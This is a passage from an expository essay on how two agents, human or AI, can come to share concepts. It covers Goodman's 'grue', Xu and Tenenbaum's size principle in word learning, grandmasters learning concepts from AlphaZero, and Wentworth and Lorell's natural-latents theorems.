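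The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language anyone speaks. In his view, mass and electric charge are perfectly natural, and other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. If several readings fit a speaker's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. So a word that could mean either "green" or "grue" means "green", even though someone could grow up finding "grue" simpler.

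Lewis's proposal breaks Goodman's symmetry, but it is a theory of what words refer to, not of how a listener learns what they refer to. A listener whose prior favours "grue" will misunderstand "green" even if Lewis is right. To be understood, a speaker also needs the listener's prior to favour natural properties. A creature that expected emeralds to be grue would make bad predictions after 2100, which puts some pressure on its prior to favour natural properties, but only after that date.

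Yudkowsky suggests a version that a learner could apply, which is to draw simple boundaries around things that cluster together. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because a learner must already have divided things up a little before it can see where they cluster. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents is a more exact attempt to specify which variables two agents should have in common. But naturalness does not settle every choice, since "dog" and "dalmatian" both seem to be good categories and a dalmatian is an example of each.

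The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats translation as an empirical question. Suppose some symbol in the speaker's brain becomes active whenever the speaker says "gavagai". With enough observations, we could learn whether that symbol predicts rabbits better than storms. If no situation the speaker would ordinarily meet distinguishes "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", Armstrong counts the two as synonymous. An investigator might still find a difference inside the speaker's head, for example if a variable for "part of an animal" became active along with the symbol.

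In an extraordinary situation, the two readings might apply to different things. Armstrong says we would then not know whether the speaker had meant one of them all along or was extending the word to a new case. For most of history, for example, the woman who gave birth to a child was also the woman whose egg it came from, so nobody needed to decide which of them "mother" meant. After doctors learned to implant one woman's embryo in another, courts had to decide, and earlier uses of the word did not make the answer clear.

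Armstrong's view is a good answer to Quine, whose rival translations never lead to different behaviour. It is a weaker answer to Goodman, because "green" and "grue" count as synonymous until 2100, yet a speaker who wants to be understood after that date has to rule out "grue" beforehand.

### How people learn a word from a few examples

A child may still be unsure what a word means even after dismissing rabbit parts and meanings like "grue". *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences* (2019) gives the example of someone calling a spotted dog a "puziv". The word could mean Fido, dalmatian, dog, animal or entity. Hearing more dalmatians called "puziv" would rule out "Fido" but none of the others, so a learner who only crosses off contradicted meanings could never use these examples to narrow the meaning further.

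Xu and Tenenbaum argue that people notice a suspicious coincidence. If "puziv" meant "dog", it would be odd for the first three examples all to be dalmatians. To make this exact, suppose that a hypothesis h covers |h| objects, and that the speaker picks each example at random from everything the word covers. If h is correct, the chance of picking any particular object is 1/|h|. The picks are independent, so for n examples the chances multiply:

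P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h covers all the examples, and 0 otherwise

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. When two hypotheses both fit, the smaller one makes the examples more probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose there are 100 dogs, of which 10 are dalmatians. One dalmatian has a probability of 1/10 under "dalmatian" and 1/100 under "dog", so the evidence favours "dalmatian" by 10 to 1. For three dalmatians, the probabilities are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, so the evidence favours "dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1, even though none of the examples contradicts "dog". The three strawberries made a listener doubt "red fruit" for the same reason.

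Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 students, who were told to help a puppet that spoke a different language. The students saw one or three photographs of things the puppet called, say, "feps", and then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs. The examples were animals, vegetables or vehicles, and the percentages below are averages over all three. After one example, such as a dalmatian, students chose 96% of the other dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After three dalmatians, they still chose 95% of the other dalmatians, but only 16% of the other dogs. After three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91% of the other dogs, and after a dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they chose 87% of the remaining animals.

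Children aged three and four did much the same with toys, though less consistently. In one experiment with 36 children, they extended the word to 31% of the other members of the basic category, such as other dogs, after one example, but to only 13% after three similar ones. Another experiment with 36 children tested whether they were just counting how often they heard the word. Children who saw one object labelled three times extended the word to 40% of the other members of the basic category, while those who saw three similar objects labelled once each extended it to only 6%. A learner that just strengthened the link between a word and what it saw would have treated the two cases almost alike.

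Other researchers questioned how general the effect is. A 2011 study by Spencer and colleagues found it only when learners saw the three examples at the same time. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, tested 511 people online and found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one after another. Lewis and Frank (2018) found the same in the 12 studies of *Still suspicious*, but the order of the trials also affected the result. The effect seems to be real, though its size depends on details that the formula leaves out.

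The formula also assumes that the examples are a random sample of whatever the word covers. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum had a teacher choose all three examples for some learners. Others saw one example and had to find two more, and children got a sticker if both were right. These learners chose objects that looked like the first, so the three examples were similar because of how the learners had picked them. Both children and adults took this into account and gave the word a broader meaning than learners whose teacher had chosen the examples. Lewis and Frank's *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* repeated the study in five experiments and found the same pattern but a smaller effect. So a listener needs a correct idea of how the speaker chose the examples, as well as a suitable set of concepts. Even with both, the listener could mistake what caused the speaker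 to use the word for what the word refers to.

### Why the prior has to be shared

The size principle would not help a listener who gave every possible set of objects the same prior. After seeing three dalmatians as examples, the set containing just those three has a likelihood of (1/3)^3, or 1/27. That is 37 times the likelihood of "dalmatian", so this listener would decide that the word applies only to those three dogs. People avoid this because they give arbitrary sets almost no prior weight.

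Even two listeners who both consider "dog" and "dalmatian" can draw opposite conclusions from the same examples. With 100 dogs and 10 dalmatians, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Prior odds of "dog" to "dalmatian" | After one dalmatian | After three dalmatians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 20 to 1 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

The listener with prior odds of 20 to 1 behaves roughly like the students, guessing "dog" at first and switching to "dalmatian" after three examples. The listener with odds of a million to one is still almost certain of "dog" after three. But each further dalmatian makes "dalmatian" ten times as likely relative to "dog", and after seven the odds favour "dalmatian" by 10 to 1. A speaker can therefore overcome a large difference in priors with a few more examples, provided that the listener gives the right concept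 some prior probability and the rival concepts are broader.

More examples don't help the listener rule out a rival concept that covers as many things as the intended one. For example, a rival to "dalmatian" could cover dalmatians first seen before 2100 and just enough Siamese cats first seen afterwards to make the totals equal. The listener can only choose between the two by relying on a prior, as with "strawberry" and "thing that looks like a strawberry to the teacher".

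Xu and Tenenbaum's model shows how much the listener contributes. They built its list of possible meanings from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were, so the model began with human categories. To match the adults closely, they also had to multiply the prior for words at the level of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten. That raised the correlation with the adults' choices from 0.89 to 0.99 but did not improve the match with the children. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that new words tend to be at this level. If so, a listener who knew no language would lack this part of the prior.

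The experiments are good evidence about how people choose among concepts they already have, but weaker evidence about how anyone acquires a new one, because even the children were familiar with dogs, trucks and peppers. However, Xu and Tenenbaum report similar results with unfamiliar objects that fell into clear categories.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses chess to test whether examples can convey a concept that the listener does not already have. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. The concepts came from AlphaZero, and people had to learn them.

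The researchers first had to find concepts. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations and settles on one. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights for these numbers, using as few of the numbers as possible, that gave a higher total along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones. They treated each such set of weights as a candidate concept and collected other positions where it also separated good continuations from bad ones.

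The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts by testing whether each was teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version about the best move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct a concept more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of those that remained.

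Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen continuations, and finally solved new ones. Nobody named or described the concepts, or told the players which puzzles belonged together.

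| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) beforehand and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. One concept involved quiet moves that improve a piece's position and prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

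Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because four players is a very small sample. They also say the solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so it can't show whether the players improved by learning the specific concepts or by looking for strange moves. In the tests on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which did include such a comparison, training on the positions for one concept helped more than training on random positions, but it also improved play in random positions. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could also have been general.

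A correct move is also only indirect evidence of a shared concept, because a player might have solved the new puzzles in a different way from AlphaZero. Even the researchers could not say exactly what two of the puzzles for the quiet-move concept had in common. Still, the results give some support to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that people could adopt an alien concept without translating it.

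The grandmasters already had a lot in common with AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, even though it was trained without human games. The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. Schut and colleagues took their new concepts from AlphaZero's later layers, so those concepts may have been fairly far from anything the players knew. But the players already understood the rules, the pieces and the point of a sacrifice. Someone who had never seen a chessboard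 would have been like Wittgenstein's newcomer, and could have learned very little from the same puzzles.

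## When can one agent's concept be recovered from another's?

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero partly because they already had much in common with it. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about how much two agents must have in common before one is certain to have the other's concept in some form. They let the two agents explain the world in quite different ways, as Quine said was possible. The concepts that can still be recovered are a kind of latent variable that Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent.

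### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a grower fills two boxes from one crate, which is equally likely to hold strawberries or cherries. For each box, the grower tosses a coin to decide between a red ribbon and a white one. Let X1 be the fruit and ribbon of the first box, and X2 the fruit and ribbon of the second. Alice and Bob each have a model of the boxes, and the theorem assumes that they give every outcome the same probability:

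P_Alice(x1, x2) = P_Bob(x1, x2)

They can disagree about anything else in the world. But they must divide what they see in the same way, here into a first box and a second box, and each must have a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between the two. Wentworth and Lorell call this last condition mediation. Writing Λ for the latent variable, it is:

P(x1, x2 | Λ) = P(x1 | Λ) × P(x2 | Λ)

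The fruit in the crate meets this condition. Normally you can learn what is in the second box by opening the first, but if you already know that the crate held strawberries, you learn nothing new about the second box by doing so.

Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable also meets a condition called redundancy, which says that each observable is enough to determine it:

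H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0

You can identify the fruit from either box alone, so the fruit meets this condition too. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. You would measure almost the same temperature in any small region of the gas, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in a distant region.

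### Why the theorem holds

Suppose some value of Bob's variable left the fruit uncertain, with a 70% chance of strawberries and a 30% chance of cherries. Bob's variable mediates, so the two boxes are independent given that value. There would then be a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of strawberries in the first box and cherries in the second. But this mismatch never happens, because both boxes come from the same crate. In general, if the chance of strawberries is p, the chance of this mismatch is p(1 − p), which is zero only if p is 0 or 1. So every value of Bob's variable determines the fruit.

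The same argument works for anything Alice can read from each observable alone. Bob's variable may contain more information than hers. For example, it could be the crate's serial number, if the grower never uses the same number for both fruits. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, his variable and Alice's determine each other.

Bob can't avoid having a concept of the fruit by using a variable that records only whether the first box has one of two combinations, "strawberries with red ribbon" or "cherries with white ribbon". This variable leaves the fruit completely uncertain, but it doesn't mediate, because Bob could still infer the fruit in the second box from the fruit in the first.

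The theorem also shows that the redundancy condition is necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent variable, which mediates trivially because someone who knows everything about the first box has nothing left to learn about it from the second. For Alice's variable to follow from whatever Bob uses, it must follow from X1 alone. Bob could also use X2, so it must follow from X2 alone too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. For instance, if Alice's variable were "the fruit, and the ribbon on the first box", Bob could not recover the ribbon if he used X2.

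This argument assumes that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which follows from every variable Bob might have but tells her nothing. The argument also assumes that the guarantee must hold for every possible Bob. A concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate to a particular Bob, such as one who also tracks the ribbon on the first box.

### When the conditions nearly hold

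Most variables meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version with errors. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the number of bits that Y reveals about X on average. If A is Alice's variable and B is Bob's, the bound is:

H(A | B) ≤ I(X1; X2 | B) + H(A | X1) + H(A | X2)

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the dependence between the observables that Bob's variable leaves unexplained. The other two terms are the redundancy errors.

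*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the bound. Suppose Bob knows B but is still unsure about A, and someone shows him X1. His remaining uncertainty about A is at most H(A|X1). X1 removed the rest by supplying information it shares with A beyond B. X2 also contains all but at most H(A|X2) bits of that information, and X1 and X2 share only I(X1; X2|B) bits beyond B, so X1 removed at most H(A|X2) + I(X1; X2|B) bits. Bob's original uncertainty, H(A|B), is therefore at most H(A|X1) + H(A|X2) + I(X1; X2|B).

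*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small H(A|B) means that Bob can usually guess Alice's value correctly. He can, because a standard inequality limits the probability that his best guess is wrong to at most half of H(A|B), measured in bits. If H(A|B) is 0.1 bits, he is wrong at most 5% of the time.

### Two tasters who usually agree

Now suppose two people taste the same strawberry and each call it ripe or unripe. Each says "ripe" half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. X1 and X2 are their verdicts.

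This case has no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires a value that Alice can compute from either taster's verdict alone, with the same result every time. But every combination of verdicts sometimes occurs, so she must assign the same value to "ripe" from the first taster as to both "ripe" and "unripe" from the second. The same is true of "unripe" from the first taster. The value is therefore a constant, which cannot explain why the tasters tend to agree.

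Alice could use the first taster's verdict as her variable. It mediates, but the second verdict doesn't determine it, which leaves a redundancy error of:

H(X1 | X2) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

She could also use a constant. That has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is all the information the verdicts share, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

If Alice uses the first verdict and Bob uses the second, they make identical predictions and both variables mediate, yet their variables disagree 10% of the time. A more intuitive choice for Alice would be the strawberry's true ripeness. Suppose that ripe and unripe strawberries are equally common and each taster independently makes a mistake 5.3% of the time. This produces the same pattern of verdicts, and ripeness explains all the agreement between the verdicts. But each verdict leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about ripeness, and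 if Bob uses the first verdict as his variable, he will be wrong about ripeness 5.3% of the time.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the problem to two measures of what two variables share. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured the largest variable that someone could compute with certainty from either of the two alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner measured the least information that a variable could carry about the pair while explaining all of their dependence. Mutual information always lies between the two measures or equals them.

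| Measure | Boxes of fruit | Tasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variable that either observable determines (Gács and Körner) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Simplest full explanation of the dependence (Wyner) | 1 bit | 0.873 bits |

An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal, and a little noise is enough to make them differ. If the grower chose the fruit for 1% of second boxes by tossing a coin, the two boxes would still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of fruits would then be possible, so the exact natural latent would no longer exist.

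### A thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example where the errors are small. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because once she knows it, the first batch gives her no further information about the second.

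The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines it too. If the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads. Carol can be in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. Averaged over every possible bias, the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell apply that error to both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave as an exercise the proof that 0.058 bits is enough, since the first batch has no error. So if Bob thinks only in terms of the bias, he can guess the median of Carol's first batch and be wrong less than 3% of the time.

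The median is not a natural latent, because someone who knows only that the first batch had a majority of heads could predict the second batch better by learning whether the first had 510 heads or 900. The example works because Alice's variable only has to be readable from each batch, while Bob's only has to mediate between them. Alice can therefore be confident that Bob has counterparts to some concepts that explain very little.

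### Agents who almost agree

People and AI systems will rarely make exactly the same predictions, and agents whose predictions nearly agree need not have nearly equivalent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

In one example, a channel transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2 to the power of minus 50, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual information-theoretic measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, is only about 50 bits. Yet the whole message is very nearly a natural latent in Alice's model, while in Bob's model a constant is, and a constant carries no information about the message.

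Commenters on the post questioned whether this should count as near agreement, since the two agents seem to live in very different worlds. They also argued that a little evidence should sometimes change a person's concepts, as when one decisive experiment settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Both objections are good. Alice expects a perfect copy and Bob expects noise, so they disagree about nearly every transmission. The example seems to count more against this measure of distance than against translation between agents whose everyday predictions are similar.

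Wentworth and Lorell accept that a different measure might work, but they are reluctant to drop this one because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics. They suggest instead that agents use a particular natural latent, built by redrawing each observable at random given all the others. They later proved a bound on how far apart two agents' versions of this latent can be, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows. A version of the theory based on description length avoids the problem by having the agents share the data itself rather than a set of probabilities.

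The requirement matters most when an AI system predicts much better than people do. If the system can forecast next month's storms and a farmer cannot, the exact theorem doesn't establish whether the farmer's concept of a storm follows from the system's variables. The theorem could still apply to the contents of a fruit box, which the farmer and the system can predict about equally well.

### Agreeing on how to divide the observations

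Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the agents divide what they observe. A single roll of a die gives very little information about the die's bias, so the bias is far from redundant across individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the next 500 as another, and each set gives a good estimate of the bias. Similarly, nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, but a photograph of its head or tail is usually enough.

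Readers of an earlier post, *Natural latents the math*, discussed a case in which the obvious split, into whole objects, may fail. Every day, someone takes one doughnut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same proportion of large doughnuts, but only the first two have the same proportion of vanilla ones. The three doughnuts may have no natural latent, because flavour connects only the first two. One reader suggested splitting each doughnut into a size and a flavour, so that the sizes could have a natural latent of their own.

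The same reader warned that because almost everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else, someone free to choose the split could find something in common among almost any objects. A good method should find the concept "tree" in a thousand trees, but no concept in a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers.

One reply was that space and time would supply most of the split. An agent's sensors are in particular places at particular times, so its observations already come in local pieces, though agents can still choose larger or smaller ones. This is plausible for two cameras in the same room, but less helpful for a concept like "recession" or "promise", whose instances have no obvious boundaries in space.

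### How common are natural latents?

Since a little noise destroys exact natural latents, the theory depends on approximate ones. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) asks how small the errors can be, and measures redundancy in a more forgiving way. It asks how much the second observable would still reveal about a variable to someone who has already seen the first, and calls this the remainder. There is one remainder for each observable, and for any variable Λ they obey a simple rule:

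sum of the two remainders = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + mediation error

For the tasters, ripeness carries 0.873 bits of information about the verdicts, the verdicts share 0.531 bits, and the mediation error is zero. The remainders therefore add up to 0.342 bits.

The rule gives exact limits when both observables are measurements that follow a bell curve. If a variable explains all the dependence between two such measurements, its remainder for at least one of them must be at least a minimum that approaches half a bit as their correlation approaches 1. This minimum drops to zero only when the measurements are identical. Similarly, suppose Alice and Bob each watch a long run of rolls of the same die. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of precision however many rolls she had already seen.

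An agent can reduce the remainder by leaving a little of the dependence unexplained. For two highly correlated measurements, the best compromise keeps the mediation error and both remainders at about a fifth of a bit. This is small compared with the roughly 2.8 bits that the measurements share at a correlation of 0.99. When measurements share very little, there may be no common variable worth having. The tasters are close to that point. If they agreed only 88% of the time, a constant would have a smaller total error than either taster's verdict.

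The same series's *Introduction* also describes observers who see many features at once. In that case, the best shared variable keeps the features on which their views overlap strongly and drops the others entirely, so a shared concept would lose features one by one rather than gradually blur. The real world is not even approximately bell-shaped in this way, as the *Introduction* notes, so these exact figures are only a guide.

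Another difficulty is that natural latents come in two kinds, and the translation theorem needs the stronger kind. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the weaker kind, a stochastic natural latent, with a foggy mirror and goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. Suppose that once you have observed either one, the other tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. The temperature then has small remainders, even though neither observation tells you exactly what it is. You can nearly read off the stronger kind, a deterministic natural latent, from each observation. An example is whether the temperature is in the range that makes the mirror fog up.

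The distinction matters because stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data but give a weaker guarantee. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* had argued for a form of the theorem that guaranteed only a stochastic translation, meaning one that includes some randomness. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof that nobody could repair.

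A year later, Lorell proved the result with the help of AI models, as *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) reports, and a computer checked every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. In the tasters' case, the total error is 0.342 bits for ripeness and 0.469 bits for the first verdict, about 1.4 times as much. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows the deterministic one an error of almost 1.8 bits, which makes the bound useless for a yes-or-no concept, while a factor of 96 allows less than 0.1 bits.

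None of this shows how many human concepts are natural latents. A reviewer of *Natural latents the math* writes that nobody yet knows which properties of an environment produce many of them. Another reader, a former scientist, had never worried that an AI system would invent a physics without temperature or pressure, but was glad to have a proof of why it should not. Physics may be the easiest case, because many separate parts of a gas carry the same information. It is harder to tell from a photograph whether a strawberry is real or a perfect plastic copy, and whether somebody consented may leave no trace in anything both agents observe.

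### A translation can exist without anyone finding it

The theorem shows that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone can compute the function. In simple forms of public-key encryption, for example, the coded message and the public key together determine the original text, so the text's conditional entropy given both is zero. Yet someone without the private key may have no practical way to read it. Bob's variable could likewise determine the fruit in a form Alice could never decode. Wentworth and Lorell say that their result ensures translation "in principle", and that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

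One existing method for finding shared variables, from *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023), estimates from samples which information two variables share and which belongs to only one of them. It uses a more flexible version of Gács and Körner's measure, so it doesn't require the exact probabilities.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how a researcher studying a neural network's internals could use the theorem. Suppose Alice's concept is the bias of a die, and a network has learned to predict rolls of the same die. The researcher looks for activity in the network that mediates between two batches of rolls and that can be estimated fairly precisely from either batch. If some activity passes both tests, it must approximately match Alice's concept, even if nobody has given the network a labelled example.

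This has an advantage over pointing at examples because it relies on conditions that a researcher can check instead of the shared prior that Xu and Tenenbaum's learners needed. But the researcher must still know which observables Alice's concept connects, and these are clear for a die but much less clear for "harm".

The errors that limit the match are also averages over ordinary cases, so they can be small even when the two concepts always differ on a rare kind of case. Suppose Alice's "strawberry" and the network's nearest variable differ only when someone presents a plastic strawberry, which happens once in a thousand cases. The remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.011 bits, far less than the bound in Carol's example. A speaker who cares about plastic strawberries would have to test for them separately.

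## Can two agents settle on the same categories from shared observations alone?

People who point at things rarely say which observables their concept connects, yet others usually understand them. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell ask how this works. Their example has a customer and a barman who are both ideal learners of Solomonoff's type, which favour short descriptions. The customer, in a foreign country, points to an unfamiliar drink and says, "One of those, please." The barman points to a picture on the menu to check, and the customer says yes and gets the kind of drink they expected.

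The order could easily go wrong if the customer sorts drinks by colour and the barman sorts them by strength. The customer might point at a blue drink and get a pink one with the same amount of alcohol. The two can't exchange nearly enough examples to learn each other's categories from scratch, so each has to independently choose categories that the other will also choose. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. For example, two people who agreed to meet in a city but forgot to say where might both go to the main railway station.

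### A summary of what the drinks have in common

Wentworth and Lorell's answer uses a version of natural latents in which description length replaces probability. Each drink x_i is a string of bits that records everything the agents observe about it. An agent looks for a summary Λ of what the drinks have in common, from which a fixed reference computer can rebuild each drink once it also has a remainder for that drink. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

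- Mediation: Λ and all the remainders together are within ε bits of the shortest description of all the drinks.
- Redundancy: for each drink, Λ and some remainder are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink alone.

Suppose four glasses of the same cocktail share a 1,000-bit recipe, and each has another 5,000 bits of detail, such as where its ice is floating. The shortest description of one glass is 6,000 bits, and the shortest description of all four is 21,000, because the recipe only has to appear once. The recipe satisfies both mediation and redundancy. An empty summary fails mediation, because the description of each glass would have to repeat the recipe, for a total of 24,000 bits. A full record of the first glass satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because a description of the second glass would also include the details of the first and take 11,000 bits instead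 of 6,000.

Now suppose that Λ meets the mediation condition and that another agent's summary, Λ′, meets the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that:

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, K(x) is the description length of all the drinks, and O means "at most some constant multiple of". If each summary meets both conditions, a short program converts either into the other.

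The proof first shows that Λ′ is easy to recover from any single drink. Λ′ and its remainder form a nearly shortest program for that drink, and very few programs of that length print it. A computer could therefore run all programs of that length and use a short index number to pick out the right one. Mediation means that once you have Λ, one drink gives you almost no further information about another. Anything in Λ′ missing from Λ would be present in both drinks, so there can't be much of it.

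In a bar that serves only vodka, this is all the barman and the customer need. The barman pours a new glass that fits his summary, plus some random detail. Since the customer's summary is nearly equivalent, the glass fits that too, and the customer gets a vodka rather than some unrelated object.

However, summaries that differ by only a few bits can make very different predictions. Suppose the barman's summary includes the rule "from 2100 onwards, pour water", which adds perhaps 100 bits. His summary still describes every glass so far almost as briefly as the customer's does, and the bound treats the two as nearly the same, but they disagree about what he will pour from 2100 onwards. Two agents who each found the shortest summary would leave the rule out. The conditions only require a summary that is nearly the shortest, so they don't fully exclude concepts like "grue".

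### Eight drinks in three groups

Most bars serve more than one kind of drink, so the customer and the barman also have to agree on which drinks belong together. Wentworth and Lorell imagine eight drinks. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have a natural latent Λa, drinks 3 and 4 have another, Λb, and drinks 6 and 8 have a third, Λc. The three groups are independent, so describing all eight drinks together takes about as many bits as describing the three groups separately.

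If such a grouping exists, it is the only one. We can show this by drawing a line between two drinks whenever describing them together is shorter than describing them separately. Every pair within a group gets a line, because both drinks contain the group's summary, and no pair from different groups does. The groups are therefore the sets of drinks connected by lines, so anyone who draws the lines finds the same groups. If the barman split the first group into 1 and 2 on one side and 5 and 7 on the other, the halves wouldn't be independent, because they would share Λa. Drinks 3 and 6 have nothing in common, so if he merged the other two groups, a summary contained in all four drinks would be empty and couldn't account for what drinks 3 and 4 share.

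When the customer points at drink 7, the barman finds it in the first group and makes another drink from his version of Λa. One example is enough because they had already settled on the same three categories, so pointing only has to select one of them. Xu and Tenenbaum's students had a harder task, because a dalmatian could be an example of either dalmatians or dogs.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that a set of drinks may have no such grouping. Drinks 1 and 2 might share one thing while 2 and 3 share another, or there might be groups within groups. The confusion between colour and strength is an example. Suppose a bar has four drinks, one for each combination of blue or pink and strong or weak. Drinks of the same colour share a dye, and drinks of the same strength share a base. The lines then connect all four drinks into a single group, but the strong blue drink and the weak pink one have nothing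 in common. The group therefore has no natural latent, and the method gives the customer and the barman no categories in the case where they most needed them.

### What the customer and the barman already share

The argument assumes that both agents observe the same drinks and have already divided the scene into drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". It therefore doesn't answer Quine's doubts about rabbits and rabbit parts.

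The agents also use the same reference computer. Wentworth and Lorell note that otherwise the length of the interpreter between their computers would add to the error terms. For minds with very different frameworks, the interpreter could be longer than the 1,000-bit cocktail recipe, and the bound would then guarantee nothing about the recipe.

Shared background knowledge may be the most demanding assumption. All real drinks are liquids in containers and obey the same physics, so without background knowledge the lines would connect everything in the bar. The agents avoid this by describing each drink given what they already know, but they have to take the same things for granted. Suppose drinks 3 and 6 both contain tonic water. A customer who has never come across tonic would count it as a lot of shared information and group the drinks together. A barman who knows tonic well needs only a few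 bits to mention it, so he may treat the drinks as unrelated.

Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most background knowledge too, so agents can also agree on what to take for granted. But to agree on that, the agents would already need some other knowledge in common. A reviewer of the post agrees that this part needs more justification, and adds that which categories are useful depends partly on what an agent cares about. For example, a customer with a nut allergy needs a category for drinks with almond syrup, even if the syrup barely changes the length of a description.

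Approximation is less of a problem for the summaries than for the groups. Wentworth and Lorell have not worked out whether the grouping is still unique when drinks are only roughly independent. But any two drinks from a group are enough to determine its summary, so two agents who sort a few drinks differently should still end up with similar concepts.

### Condensation

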